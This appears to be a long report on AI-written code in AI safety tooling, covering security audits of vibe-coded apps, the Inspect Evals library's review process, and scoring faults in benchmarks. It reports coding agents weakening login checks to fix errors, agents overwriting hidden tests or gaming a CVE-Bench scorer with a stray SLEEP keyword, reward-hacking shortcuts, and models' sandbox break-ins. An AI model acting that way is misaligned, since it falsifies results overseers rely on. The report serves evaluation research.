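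The 6,721 findings in this experiment are scanner warnings, and nobody confirmed that any of them was exploitable. Most of the improvement was in basic settings, such as security headers, which turn on extra protections in browsers. Insecure settings and outdated packages made up 59% of the findings, while the nearest equivalent categories made up less than 6% of the vulnerabilities in the audit by Deng and colleagues. Scanners easily detect a missing header, but they often miss flaws that let users open records they shouldn't have access to. So although findings fell by a third, the number of ways to break in may have fallen by much less.

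The experiment also can't separate the effect of the security wording from the effect of a longer, more detailed prompt that led the agents to build more. Still, both experiments suggest that asking for security helps, and asking takes very little effort. Neither experiment tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Does AI-written code have more vulnerabilities?

SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions, includes code that people wrote themselves. Baumann and colleagues found that agents wrote about 55% of the lines that developers saved to their projects, but individual sessions tended towards the extremes. Many sessions were vibe-coded, while in 23% of sessions in the April 2026 data the agent wrote none of the saved code.

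The researchers scanned each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings.

| Data release | New warnings per 1,000 lines, vibe-coded | New warnings per 1,000 lines, human-only |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| September 2026 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

The gap was 3.8-fold in the September data but about ninefold in April, when the collection was less than a third of the size. Such a large change in a few months suggests that the ratio depends heavily on which developers and projects are in the data. In April, vibe-coded commits also removed far more old warnings per line than human commits did (0.52 compared with 0.04), though they still added more warnings than they removed.

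The type of warning matters too. One rule produced a third of the warnings in the September data. It flags automated build scripts that refer to an outside component by a version label its owner can later move to different code. That is a real risk, but a very different one from a login page that accepts any password. Some of the gap may also come from differences in the kinds of files that people and agents were writing.

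Deng and colleagues compared their audit with figures from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a standard list of web security risks. OWASP reports broken access control in 3.74% of applications, while the audit found it in 75.5%. The researchers treat the OWASP data as a stand-in for human-led development, because most of it predates vibe coding.

This comparison can't show that AI makes broken access control 20 times as common, because the OWASP figures come from different applications and different tests. Few ordinary security tests involve four AI audits, an attempted attack and two human reviewers. Vibe-coded applications did better than the OWASP figure in only one category, risky outside components, and the researchers attribute that to their stricter definition.

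Under Egli and Balebako's rules, a fair test would include the same audit of human-written applications of similar size, age and purpose. Without that comparison, the auditors could just be finding faults that have always been common in small web projects.

### Were the builders non-experts?

The audit measured how much of the code AI wrote, not who was using the AI. An application can pass the 85% threshold whether it was made by a professional who has Claude Code write everything or a shop owner who uses Lovable. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that vibe coding includes both professional developers and people who can't program. SWE-chat's "expert nitpickers", for example, probably weren't beginners.

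The researchers' search method probably favoured people with some technical experience, because every project was on GitHub and many were built with Claude Code, which people often run by typing commands. But some builders clearly knew little about security. In one project, the agent was instructed to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which just shifts each character by a fixed amount, and then publish the result.

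Deng and colleagues argue that experienced developers make many of the same mistakes, but that code review and pre-release checks catch them, whereas non-experts often can't do those checks. That is plausible, but the audit didn't compare the two groups. In the replay experiment, which adds only a little evidence, professional wording didn't make the agent's code safer, so if expertise does help, the benefit may come mostly from checking the result.

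The 90% figure therefore describes applications that AI mostly wrote for an unknown mix of people. It can't show whether non-experts produce less secure applications than professionals who use the same agents.

### Leaked keys, exposed data and weak sandboxes

The audit's percentages don't apply directly to safety tooling, where broken access control matters mainly if the author puts the results on a shared website. But some of the same mistakes could do serious harm in an evaluation.

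An evaluation usually needs a secret key, like the one in the Caesar cipher example, to use a model through its developer's servers. Anyone who finds the key can run up charges on the owner's account, and a safety team's key might also give access to an unreleased model or one with fewer safeguards. In the audit, a third of the critical vulnerabilities were cryptographic failures in configuration files, where developers often keep such keys.

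Test data can leak just as easily. In one audited application, the agent wrote code that saved backups of the database and left the user to keep them off GitHub. The user published them there, exposing names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. If someone published an evaluation's questions and answers this way, future models might be trained on them and score well without being more capable. Leaking transcripts can be worse, since a transcript of a model passing a test for dangerous biological knowledge may contain that knowledge.

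Coding agents' habit of weakening security to fix errors puts sandboxes at risk. Suppose an evaluation crashes because the sandbox can't download a package. An agent asked to fix the crash might turn on internet access, and the evaluation would run normally. The audit doesn't show how often agents do this to sandboxes, but they did much the same thing to login checks.

Coding agents can also do damage while building the tool. Jha and colleagues note that once an agent can run commands, a flaw can affect the developer's machine and any services connected to it. If a person reviews only the finished result, the flaw may reach shared systems before that review.

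A non-expert can reduce these risks without reading code. They can ask the agent for a production-ready tool, ask it to review its changes, and name the protections that matter. Pasting in a long list of protections written for websites might lead the agent to add logins and packages the tool doesn't need. They can also open the project's page while logged out to see which files are public, and test the sandbox by having the agent try to load an ordinary website from inside it. If the page loads, the sandbox isn't isolated, though a failed attempt doesn't prove that it is.

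## Inspect Evals, a safety library built by outside contributors

Inspect Evals gives more direct evidence about safety tooling than audits of web applications do. It is a free library of more than 120 evaluations, many built by volunteers and other outside contributors. Government institutes use it to test AI models.

The history of Inspect Evals suggests that career programmers from outside AI safety research can build evaluations that specialists find useful, as long as someone checks the work. Checking turned out to be the bottleneck. In 2026 the library's maintainers stopped accepting new evaluation code, and later they stopped accepting changes from anyone they hadn't approved in advance.

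### From a set of examples to a shared library

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a collection of examples for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. The institute officially launched it that November with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. By then, over a dozen people had added evaluations. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had each been writing their own versions of the same published tests, which duplicated work and left most versions without outside review.

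The library held more than 70 evaluations by mid-2025 and more than 120 by May 2026. Its users include METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the library's version. Other users run a familiar evaluation to check that their testing setup works before they test a new model, or to investigate a strange result. An error in the library can therefore mislead people who never publish a score from it.

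Contributors mostly ported existing evaluations, rewriting tests from research papers to run in Inspect. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, the maintainers generally turned down tests that an individual had designed but nobody had published or adopted. They also wanted earlier results for at least one leading model, so contributors, unlike people designing a new evaluation, usually knew roughly what score the finished program should produce. The library is therefore better evidence about who can turn a test into code than about who can design one.

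### How volunteers added an evaluation

Many volunteers worked in five-week groups, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025). One project manager oversaw five to ten engineers. Before writing code, each volunteer wrote a plan covering what the test would measure, how it would score answers and how to verify the result. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan, and later the draft code.

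Volunteers also worked in pairs, running each other's evaluations on part of the data. The maintainers ran automated tests on every contribution and read logs to see whether a leading model or a person could complete the tasks. Reading the logs can reveal a broken tool that makes a capable model look weak, or reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task.

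The main numerical check was whether leading models scored within 5% of their published results. This was sensible but rough, because contributors often had to limit costs by running only $100 worth of questions, or 10–20% of the data. If the published score is 60%, a perfect port tested on 100 random questions would miss that score by more than five points about one time in four, by chance alone. A port that marked one in twenty correct answers wrong would still pass about two times in three.

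A mismatch could also occur when the new code is correct, since papers often leave out the exact model settings. And a matching score doesn't rule out a mistake in the original. Abbas and colleagues list buggy original code among their main obstacles, and a faithful port of a faulty scorer would closely match the published results.

The people who ran this process were mostly experienced programmers. In a funding request from autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact listed six people, five of whom had careers in software. The main senior engineer had 20 years' experience and had started as a volunteer. The technical lead had spent about a year and a half as a research engineer at the UK AI Security Institute. The sixth person was a student researching interpretability.

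There is less information about the outside contributors. A software engineer at the data company Cloudera and a member of Harvard's AI safety student group were among those who wrote in support of the request. Another supporter, Duong, already maintained several open-source interpretability tools and later reported 25 accepted changes to Inspect Evals and 28 to Inspect itself. Some of these people were new to evaluations, but none was obviously new to programming. Arcadia Impact chose whom to ask, though, so these supporters may not be typical of the volunteers.

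### Too little time to review

Every contribution takes up a reviewer's time, so the library's success made it harder to keep up with reviews. Arcadia Impact, which had run the library under contract to the UK AI Security Institute since January 2025, asked donors for $50,000 to cover three months.

The maintainers aimed to respond to a new pull request or bug report within three days and to follow up on pull requests within 24 hours. Arcadia Impact estimated from past data that meeting these targets more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering work, apparently per week, but it expected to have fewer than 45. It had asked to increase its staffing from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 3, but budget limits and a new tax requirement had reduced staffing to 1.2.

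The 68 hours left no time for growth or urgent requests, and almost none to look for unreported faults. Donors provided the $50,000. Two of them, the safety researchers Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn, said a larger funder should take over.

Arcadia Impact had also asked users what was wrong with the library. Six people at the UK AI Security Institute and two at CAISI replied in detail. Some didn't trust the evaluations enough to use them without doing their own checks, so several organisations were again duplicating each other's work.

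Some of the reported faults were crashes, but others produced no error message. For example, a tool might be set up badly, or a model might cheat without the evaluation detecting it. Updates to outside packages caused both kinds of fault. Some evaluations stopped working after one major update, and in other cases an evaluation could start behaving differently without anyone noticing.

Eight replies are too few to show how common these faults were, and Arcadia Impact had a reason to stress them because it wanted money to fix them. But it had little to gain from inventing silent errors in its own product. Other staff at the UK institute praised the library warmly in the same document, and one called its evaluations high-quality. Both views can be right, because a library of 90 evaluations can contain many good ones and still leave users unsure which ones are good.

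Arcadia Impact blamed the original research code, whose authors hadn't written it for high-stakes testing and had little incentive to test it thoroughly. It didn't blame volunteers or coding assistants. A few months earlier, Abbas and colleagues had warned that an error in a library used by many groups can spread to all of their results.

### Rules for people who use agents

The maintainers encourage contributors to use coding agents. They think agents currently work best in what they call "centaur" mode, in which a person and an AI combine their strengths. They present this as their own experience and don't claim to have measured it.

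The Inspect Evals maintainers accept AI-written code and documentation that meets their standards. Their main condition is that a person must review and test all AI-written code before submitting it. An agent may open a pull request only as a draft, which stays a draft until the person has reviewed it. The maintainers also don't want to talk to an AI without knowing it, and they require people to write their own replies to human reviewers.

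The guide doesn't require programming experience, but a contributor who can't read code could do only the testing, not the review.

Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* sets out what a new evaluation needed when the library still accepted them. Contributors had to supply a summary of the code's quality, an analysis of the transcripts from each model they tested and a report on validity. The validity report assessed whether the evaluation's name was accurate, its dataset was suitable and its scorer measured the right thing. The maintainers recommended having an agent prepare all of these, because doing them by hand is "quite a lot of work". An agent could therefore write both an evaluation and the report on its validity. Contributors could spot-check and correct the agent's work, and a human maintainer reviewed the code before accepting it.

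Inspect Evals has a file of instructions for coding agents, *AGENTS.md*. Under these instructions, an agent that updates an evaluation to meet the checklist flags its doubts by rating how confident it is that it understands each item.

| Confidence | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| High | Fixes the problem, if there is one, and ticks the item |
| Medium | Writes its questions in a file called UNCERTAINTIES.md, then does its best |
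| Low | Writes its questions in the file and leaves the item alone |

A busy reviewer can use the file to decide where to look first, but it is useful only if agents recognize when they might be wrong. An agent that confidently misunderstands an item will tick it without leaving a note. Given how badly agents judged code in *Built on Broken Assumptions*, an empty file is weak evidence that the agent made no mistakes.

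A separate agent then gives each pull request its first review. It reads the changed code, compares it with the checklist and posts a list of problems. It doesn't run the evaluation or check that it works. Its comment ends with a reminder that a human must still review the change.

Another agent-run check scans transcripts for signs that a result is invalid, such as a network failure, a correct answer in the wrong format or a success through reward hacking. The maintainers consider an error rate of 10% or less good and 5% or less ideal. At a 10% rate, the score could be ten points too high or too low if all the errors went in the same direction. The maintainers acknowledge that the scan can also miss subtler problems.

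These rules rely heavily on human review, which has limits even when experts do it. The maintainers haven't published figures on how many errors each check catches, so it isn't clear how well the whole system works.

### From library to register

On May 8, 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep each new evaluation in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. The library's website lists the evaluation with instructions for running it. Evaluations already in the library stay there.

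The maintainers gave two reasons. The first was conflicts between outside packages. If one evaluation needs an old version of a package and another needs the new version, a single installation can't easily satisfy both. Requiring a specific version of each package keeps results stable but creates these conflicts, and the workarounds made the library harder to use.

The second was that putting every submission through thorough quality checks created what the maintainers called "unreasonable amounts of friction". Users wanted evaluations they could rely on, and the maintainers saw no easy way to guarantee that without such checks. They compared their position to that of Helm, a tool for installing software on servers, whose shared collection of packages also grew too large to manage in one place.

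The maintainers don't mention AI-written code in either reason. Agents may have increased the number of submissions or saved reviewers time, but the maintainers haven't said that either affected their decision.

| | Library, before May 8, 2026 | Register, since then |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code is | In the shared library | In the author's repository, fixed at one version |
| Validity report and transcript analysis | Required | Not required |
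| Quality standards | Required | Recommended |
| Automated review | Looked for poor code and missing tests | Checks that the evaluation exists, matches its description and is safe to run |
| Human maintainer | Judged the code's quality and correctness | Reviews the listing |

According to the Inspect Evals user guide, simple automatic checks first confirm that the repository is public and that the listed version exists. For a new or substantially changed listing, Claude then reads the code to check that each task has a dataset and a scorer, and that the description is accurate. It also looks for security problems, such as code that steals passwords or runs a model's code with the "local" option, which provides no sandbox. A failed check blocks the listing, though a maintainer can override Claude's verdict.

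None of these checks verifies that the scorer marks correct answers as correct. An evaluation with a shifted answer key could pass them all, because it would still have a dataset and a scorer and do roughly what its description says.

The register does solve one of the silent problems from 2025. Because each listing points to one fixed version of the author's code, an author can't change an evaluation without users noticing, and adding or updating one evaluation can't break another. But users must now do more of the checking themselves, and having to do so was already one of their main complaints about the old library. The maintainers plan to help by showing which standards each evaluation meets, and they may later set minimum standards for listing.

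Publishing an evaluation has become much easier for a generalist with a coding agent. But a listing is now weaker evidence that the evaluation works, because its author no longer has to persuade an experienced reviewer that the test measures what it is meant to measure.

### Pre-approved contributors only

For a while after May, outsiders could still fix bugs in the evaluations already in the library. By September 25, only pre-approved contributors could propose changes, according to a notice in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026). The institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on November 23, carries the same notice. By then, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating the risks of advanced AI, had taken over maintaining the library.

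The notice gives no reason for the rule, and Generality Labs doesn't seem to have given one elsewhere. Maintainers may have been getting too many poor changes from people using agents. Other projects have had this problem. Colas, a core developer of the website management tool Wagtail, wrote that one in every two or three pull requests from new contributors seemed to come from a robot, but that is an impression of a different project. Inspect Evals had been short of reviewers since at least 2025, when its maintainers said nothing about AI-written submissions, so that shortage alone could explain the rule. Security is another possible reason, since people run this code on their own machines.

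Outsiders can still report problems. According to the notice, they should describe the fault and upload logs from an evaluation run that show it, so that the maintainers can judge its severity and cause. Reporting may suit non-experts better than writing a fix. A biologist who sees a scorer reject a correct answer can send the log without changing the code, and the maintainers get evidence of a silent error instead of an unfamiliar patch to review.

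### Should newcomers let an agent write their research code?

Unlike Inspect Evals, a newcomer's own research project often has no reviewers, and people in AI safety disagree about how to use agents in such a project.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, advises newcomers to have AI write all the code in a 30-hour research project. BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* starts from the premise that 30 hours isn't enough to learn both engineering and research, and recommends using the time to develop research taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running and what to make of a surprising result. People develop this by running many experiments, and time spent coding leaves less time for that.

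BlueDot also argues that faster coding leaves more time for writing, and that readers will judge a project by its thinking rather than by who wrote the code. Finally, it assumes that AI will remain faster at coding than people, so working with AI is a skill worth practising.

BlueDot agrees that researchers must be sure the code runs the experiment they intended. It suggests they ask the same model to summarise the code, then question it until they are confident. So despite the title, this approach isn't vibe coding in Karpathy's strict sense.

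Liu takes the opposite view in *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*. Liu's central premise is that an error in a safety experiment can look like a finding about the model. In one example, researchers train a model and try to stop it from reward hacking, but a bug sets every reward to zero. The model behaves randomly and never reward hacks, so the researchers conclude that their method worked. If others believe them, someone may release a dangerous model.

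Liu's second premise is that people without engineering training are unlikely to notice such errors. For example, they may not record which package versions the agent installed, or they may analyse results from before an important bug fix. Liu therefore wants safety researchers to adopt standard engineering practice, including automated tests, isolated environments and careful records of code and data. Bluecology's *Vibe coding with AI agents is not for scientists* (2025) made a related argument about science in general, that modelling needs precise code and statistics, but it predates today's agents.

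Both sides want the code to run the intended experiment, but they disagree about whether someone without engineering skill can check that it does. BlueDot's method looks weak here, because a model that got the request wrong may make the same mistake when it summarises the code. Feeling confident isn't a reliable sign either, since Perry's participants were falsely confident. Asking questions may still help people understand code, as it seemed to for two of the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

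Silent errors can also damage the research taste that BlueDot wants people to develop. If a scorer counted polite refusals as harmful answers, a well-behaved model would score badly, and a newcomer would draw the wrong lesson and plan the next experiment around it. Running more experiments with the same scorer wouldn't help.

Liu's argument has gaps too. Liu cites high rates of bugs in AI-written code, but a newcomer's own code might have more. For someone with only 30 hours, the realistic alternative to an agent is often a beginner's first attempt or no experiment at all. Researchers also write plenty of bad code by hand, as Arcadia Impact's complaints about the original evaluations show. Some of Liu's remedies, such as recording every package version and fixing the random settings, make an experiment repeatable but don't correct a faulty scorer, which will give the same wrong answer every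 time.

BlueDot probably has the better argument about practice projects. An experiment that teaches someone how to do research can be worthwhile even if its result is wrong, as long as nobody else relies on it.

### Throwaway experiments and shared instruments

A short project is no longer just practice once its author publishes a conclusion about how models behave, because people may keep the finding after they throw away the code. BlueDot encourages newcomers to share their work for the feedback and opportunities it brings, but readers may then cite the result without knowing that nobody checked the scorer.

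A shared evaluation needs more checking than a single published experiment because other people reuse its code. When one researcher's scorer is wrong, another group that writes its own may get a different answer and expose the mistake. But if both groups use the same faulty scorer from a shared library, they get the same wrong answer and appear to confirm each other's results.

Sharing also has the advantage that more people can notice something odd. Staff at the UK and US institutes found silent failures that the authors and reviewers had missed. But this works only if users read the results closely and report what they find. An evaluation that hardly anyone uses gets little of this benefit, and that may be true of many of the outside repositories in the register.

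The register also makes it easier for a throwaway experiment to become a tool that others use. Someone could build an evaluation in a weekend, submit a short file and have it listed on the same website as evaluations that went through full review. BlueDot's advice is reasonable for a weekend project. But before listing the evaluation, the author should test the scorer, read transcripts and explain why the score measures what it is meant to measure, as the old library required, or find someone who can do this.

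Older efforts, such as METR's evaluation hackathon, invited people who weren't comfortable with coding to submit task ideas and specifications instead (*Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon*). A person who knew a subject could contribute to a test while someone else took responsibility for the code. With an agent, the person who knows the subject can now produce the code too, but there may be no one who takes responsibility for it.

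### Are generalists building the field?

Liu describes a "surge" of sociologists, biologists and policy analysts who use agents to build safety experiments. This is plausible, since agents have made such work much easier, but Liu gives no figures for it. The essay's statistics cover only how much code AI writes.

The word "generalist" is also ambiguous. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* profiles a chief of staff who spends most of his time on recruiting, while METR, then called ARC Evals, used the word for a software engineering job in its advertisement *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*. Counting people or jobs with that label would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many safety tools come from people without specialist training.

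There is better evidence that organisations are trying to bring in outsiders. Arcadia Impact's *AI Evaluations* advertised an event for designing tasks to test advanced models before release, and 49 people attended. BlueDot gives experienced software engineers a guide to doing a first safety project in less than a week, and one option is to build tools for researchers. Attendance and course guides show interest, but they don't show who went on to build tools that others use.

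Inspect Evals is the most detailed example, but it supports only part of the claim. Outside contributors built much of the library, which major institutes rely on. Those whose backgrounds are public were mostly software engineers who didn't specialize in AI safety, so the library provides almost no evidence about what people who can't code can build.

Inspect Evals also doesn't show a steady move towards generalists. Anyone can now list an evaluation with less review than before, but only a small approved group can change the shared code. Newcomers may be building more tools while having less influence over the ones that institutes already use. Without data on how many people use the listed evaluations, it is hard to say which trend matters more.

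Researchers could answer some of this from the public record of changes to Inspect Evals. The instructions for one of the library's agent tasks have Claude add its name to the changes it saves, so researchers could count labelled changes over time, much as Deng and colleagues did for web applications. They would miss AI-written code that wasn't labelled, and they would have to ask contributors whether they could program.

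## Errors in evaluation code and what they do to results

An evaluation result is a claim about a model, such as "it solves 30% of these hacking tasks". A silent error in the code makes that claim false, often by an amount that simple arithmetic can predict. Audits have found such errors in many well-known benchmarks, which are evaluations that different groups use to compare models. Specialists built most of these benchmarks, and nobody has shown that AI wrote the faulty code. The audits therefore show how hard evaluations are to get right, but not whether coding assistants make them better or worse.

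### How scoring errors change a result

Suppose a model truly succeeds on a share p of the tasks. The scorer wrongly fails a share f of its successful attempts (false fails) and wrongly passes a share e of its unsuccessful ones (false passes). The evaluator then sees

observed success = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)e

The first term is the real successes that the scorer counts, and the second is the failures it wrongly counts as successes. If p is 30%, f is 5% and e is 10%, the terms are 28.5% and 7%, so the model appears to succeed 35.5% of the time.

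False passes matter most for weak models, because they produce many failures that the scorer can wrongly pass. If a scorer passes 10% of failures and fails 10% of successes, a model that truly succeeds 1% of the time would score about 11%. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. At the same error rates, a model that truly succeeds 50% of the time would score exactly 50%, although one verdict in ten is wrong. A score that matches a published result is therefore weak evidence that the scorer works.

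Faults outside the scorer can also distort results. If a broken tool makes 20% of the tasks impossible, a model that would otherwise solve half the tasks solves only half of the remaining 80%, so it scores 40% instead of 50%. The scorer correctly marks the impossible tasks as failed, so testing the scorer won't reveal the problem.

In a test of hazardous abilities, an underestimate like this is more dangerous than an overestimate. Suppose a company adds extra safeguards to any model that solves at least 45% of the tasks. The true score of 50% would trigger them, but the measured 40% doesn't, so the company releases the model without them. An overestimate could cause unnecessary delay and expense, but an alarming score, unlike a reassuring one, gives people a reason to examine the apparent successes and find the mistake.

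An evaluator who knew both error rates could recover the true figure:

p = (observed success − e) / (1 − f − e)

In the first example, that is 25.5% divided by 85%, or 30%. But someone has to grade a sample of attempts by hand to estimate the error rates, and the rates may differ between models. For example, a strict scorer might reject more correct answers from a model that writes long replies, and so make the better of two models look worse.

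### Faults in widely used benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether a pass means the agent did the task, whether the task requires the ability being tested, and whether the benchmark's developers report its weaknesses. The researchers applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flawed outcome checks, seven had shortcuts or impossible tasks, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

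| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | Doing nothing counts as success on requests that the agent should refuse | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Agents can overwrite the hidden tests | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests try too few kinds of input | Scores about 31 points too high |
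| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

On τ-bench, the agent that did nothing beat one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

The count of seven in ten includes any flawed benchmark, whether its scores are off by one point or by forty. The researchers chose prominent benchmarks, not a random sample, and less prominent ones may be worse because fewer people examine them.

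Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to correct CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns its contents from the delay. The scorer looked for the pause command in the database's log but didn't check that the command had run, so an agent could pass by putting the word SLEEP anywhere in a query. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. In another attack, agents could contact a server directly when they were supposed to make the web application do it. In total, the corrections reduced overestimation by 33 points.

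In May 2026, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues) described a much larger audit. It used Auto Benchmark Audit, a coding agent that reads a task's instructions, environment and grading code and reports faults. Across 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, the agent reported 14,024 major faults in 8,819 tasks (25.7%), and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

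Major faults were most common in safety and alignment benchmarks, where they affected 42.2% of tasks, compared with 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding. Safety tests often need a model or a detailed set of rules to grade free-form answers, whereas a mathematics problem usually has one numerical answer that a program can check. About half of the faults in the safety benchmarks concerned the grading.

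An AI agent produced these findings, and people checked only a few of them. Reviewers examined 56 of its reports of major faults by hand and found 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. If the stricter figure held everywhere, the share of tasks with a major fault would be closer to a fifth than a quarter. But the sample came from 12 leading benchmarks, so the agent may be more or less accurate on safety tests. The agent also misses faults. On the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, it found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers had independently fixed.

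*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions were incomplete or misleading. These faults mostly cause correct solutions to fail. Other tests were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers found weak tests in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents found them in only 4.1%, so the agents may be worse at spotting faults that let incorrect solutions pass.

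The leading models must be passing some of the broken tasks, because they reached 80.3% and could not have scored above 70% if the broken 30% were all impossible. The tests for those tasks may be weak, or the models may guess or have memorized what the hidden tests require. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for an earlier benchmark with similar problems, but has withdrawn that recommendation. It says that results like these inform its decisions about safety and release.

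Estimating how much a fault changed a score can be harder than finding the fault. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of failure. In some cases the auditors couldn't estimate the effect because nobody could reconstruct the original settings or because the benchmark didn't let users change the relevant setting.

### A safety audit with hidden errors of its own

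People who audit benchmarks can make the same mistakes. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) set out to test whether five safety benchmarks measure what they are meant to. They changed the wording or meaning of the questions and checked whether the scores of two small open models changed only when they should. Their code repeatedly gave plausible but wrong results.

Each item in the CrowS-Pairs benchmark pairs a sentence with a less stereotyped version of it. The code treated the more stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so one model's score of 0.99 looked like near-perfect fairness but meant that it almost always preferred the stereotype. On a test of truthfulness, the code couldn't find an answer in 56% of one model's replies and marked all of those replies as wrong. Rewording a question changed how many replies the code could read, so the audit's scores partly measured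 how well its own code worked.

While fixing the first faults, the researchers introduced another. Their new scorer for a toxic-language test looked for two labels among the model's 50 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). Usually neither label was there, and the scorer fell back on the same default answer, so the model seemed completely unaffected by rewording. The researchers noticed the fault only when they inspected the probabilities behind the scores.

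After all the repairs, the verdict changed for seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. This is a small case study, with 200 questions per benchmark, and Li and colleagues don't claim that other audits fail as often. But it shows why someone who asks a coding agent to fix a scorer should recheck the raw answers afterwards, even if the original fault is gone.

### Did AI write the faulty code?

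Li and colleagues don't say whether an AI assistant wrote any of their code, and the larger audits didn't examine who or what wrote the faulty code. Some of the benchmarks are older than today's coding agents. The results are best read as a rough base rate, which shows that serious faults are common even when specialists build the evaluation. Users of Inspect Evals reported similar faults. These audits can't show whether AI assistants raise the rate of serious faults by helping people build evaluations they can't check, or lower it by making thorough testing easier.

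Few documented cases exist in which AI-written code changed a safety result, and none is clear-cut. The closest is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested whether a model's safety scores change when it runs inside a scaffold, meaning software that splits up or reviews its work. Gringras, a physician who was new to AI safety, built the evaluation code mainly with Claude Opus 4.6 and used GPT and Gemini models at some stages.

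A mistake in the code that extracted multiple-choice answers created a false gap of 48 percentage points on a test of factual recall. The scores looked normal, and Gringras found the error only by reading the model's replies alongside the scores. A missing formatting step also made a model appear never to admit uncertainty. Gringras caught both faults before publishing the results, and doesn't say whether Claude wrote the faulty code.

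A keyword scorer could have distorted the results more. Gringras used a language model to judge whether replies were refusals. A scorer that searched for keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings, because it misclassified long, explanatory refusals as partial compliance. Such a scorer is quick to write and would have run without raising an error.

A scaffold that divides each question among several calls to the model lowered safety scores by 7.3 points. This apparent loss of safety arose largely because the scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the separate calls were answering a different kind of question. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested, and none for the fifth.

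At least one error did reach readers. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's earlier account of the work, gave 29.2% as the average rate at which models resisted sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. The October 2026 version of the paper gives 33.8%. It leaves out 2,000 sycophancy responses attributed to Gemini 3 Pro because an older Gemini model had produced them. The other five models averaged 33.9% in the earlier account, so the exclusion explains nearly all of the change. The mix-up could have come from AI-written code, a person's settings or the service that supplied the model.

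Another headline figure changed more, from 16.2 points in the earlier account to 4.8 in the later version. It measures how much higher models scored on a bias test when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list. The drop could reflect either a change of method or an error.

In a clearer case, AI-run analysis produced a wrong safety figure. Anthropic says it first counted three break-ins by its models instead of four because it relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff found those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. The company then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity.

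Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure under time pressure, according to the system card published with the model. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence its own tests this way, but this risk is not evidence that any score was wrong.

In a small solo project, a trivial fault in the scoring code produced a false finding. *I Found a Bug in My Own Paper* (Videnov, 2026) describes a paper which claimed that people and AI models share a "universal blind spot" in certain dilemmas, because all of them scored exactly 15 out of 100. But the scorer had no code for those dilemmas and returned a placeholder value every time. Videnov retracted the claim the next day. The identical scores revealed the fault, and a less regular error might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The claim wasn't a safety result, and Videnov doesn't say who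 or what wrote the placeholder.

AI-written graders can also come with good checks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports that AI assistants helped write the code that graded coding agents. The researchers reviewed this code and required it to accept the solutions that human developers had written for the same tasks. This is a good way to catch a grader that fails correct solutions. To check whether it also passes incorrect ones, an evaluator would need to run it on solutions known to be wrong.

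### Reading the logs

Gringras found the 48-point error by reading replies alongside their scores. Doing this systematically is called log analysis. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines it as tracking and analysing everything that goes into an agent's run, what the agent does and what comes out. A full log contains the instructions and available tools, the model's reasoning and actions, any error messages, the final answer and the grader's verdict.

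A score shows only whether the agent passed, while the log can show why.

| Fault | What a log might show | Example from Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up the answer | A visit to a page that contains it | Agents found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs |
| The agent took a shortcut | Use of something it shouldn't have seen | Coding agents read a later version of the code in the project's history |
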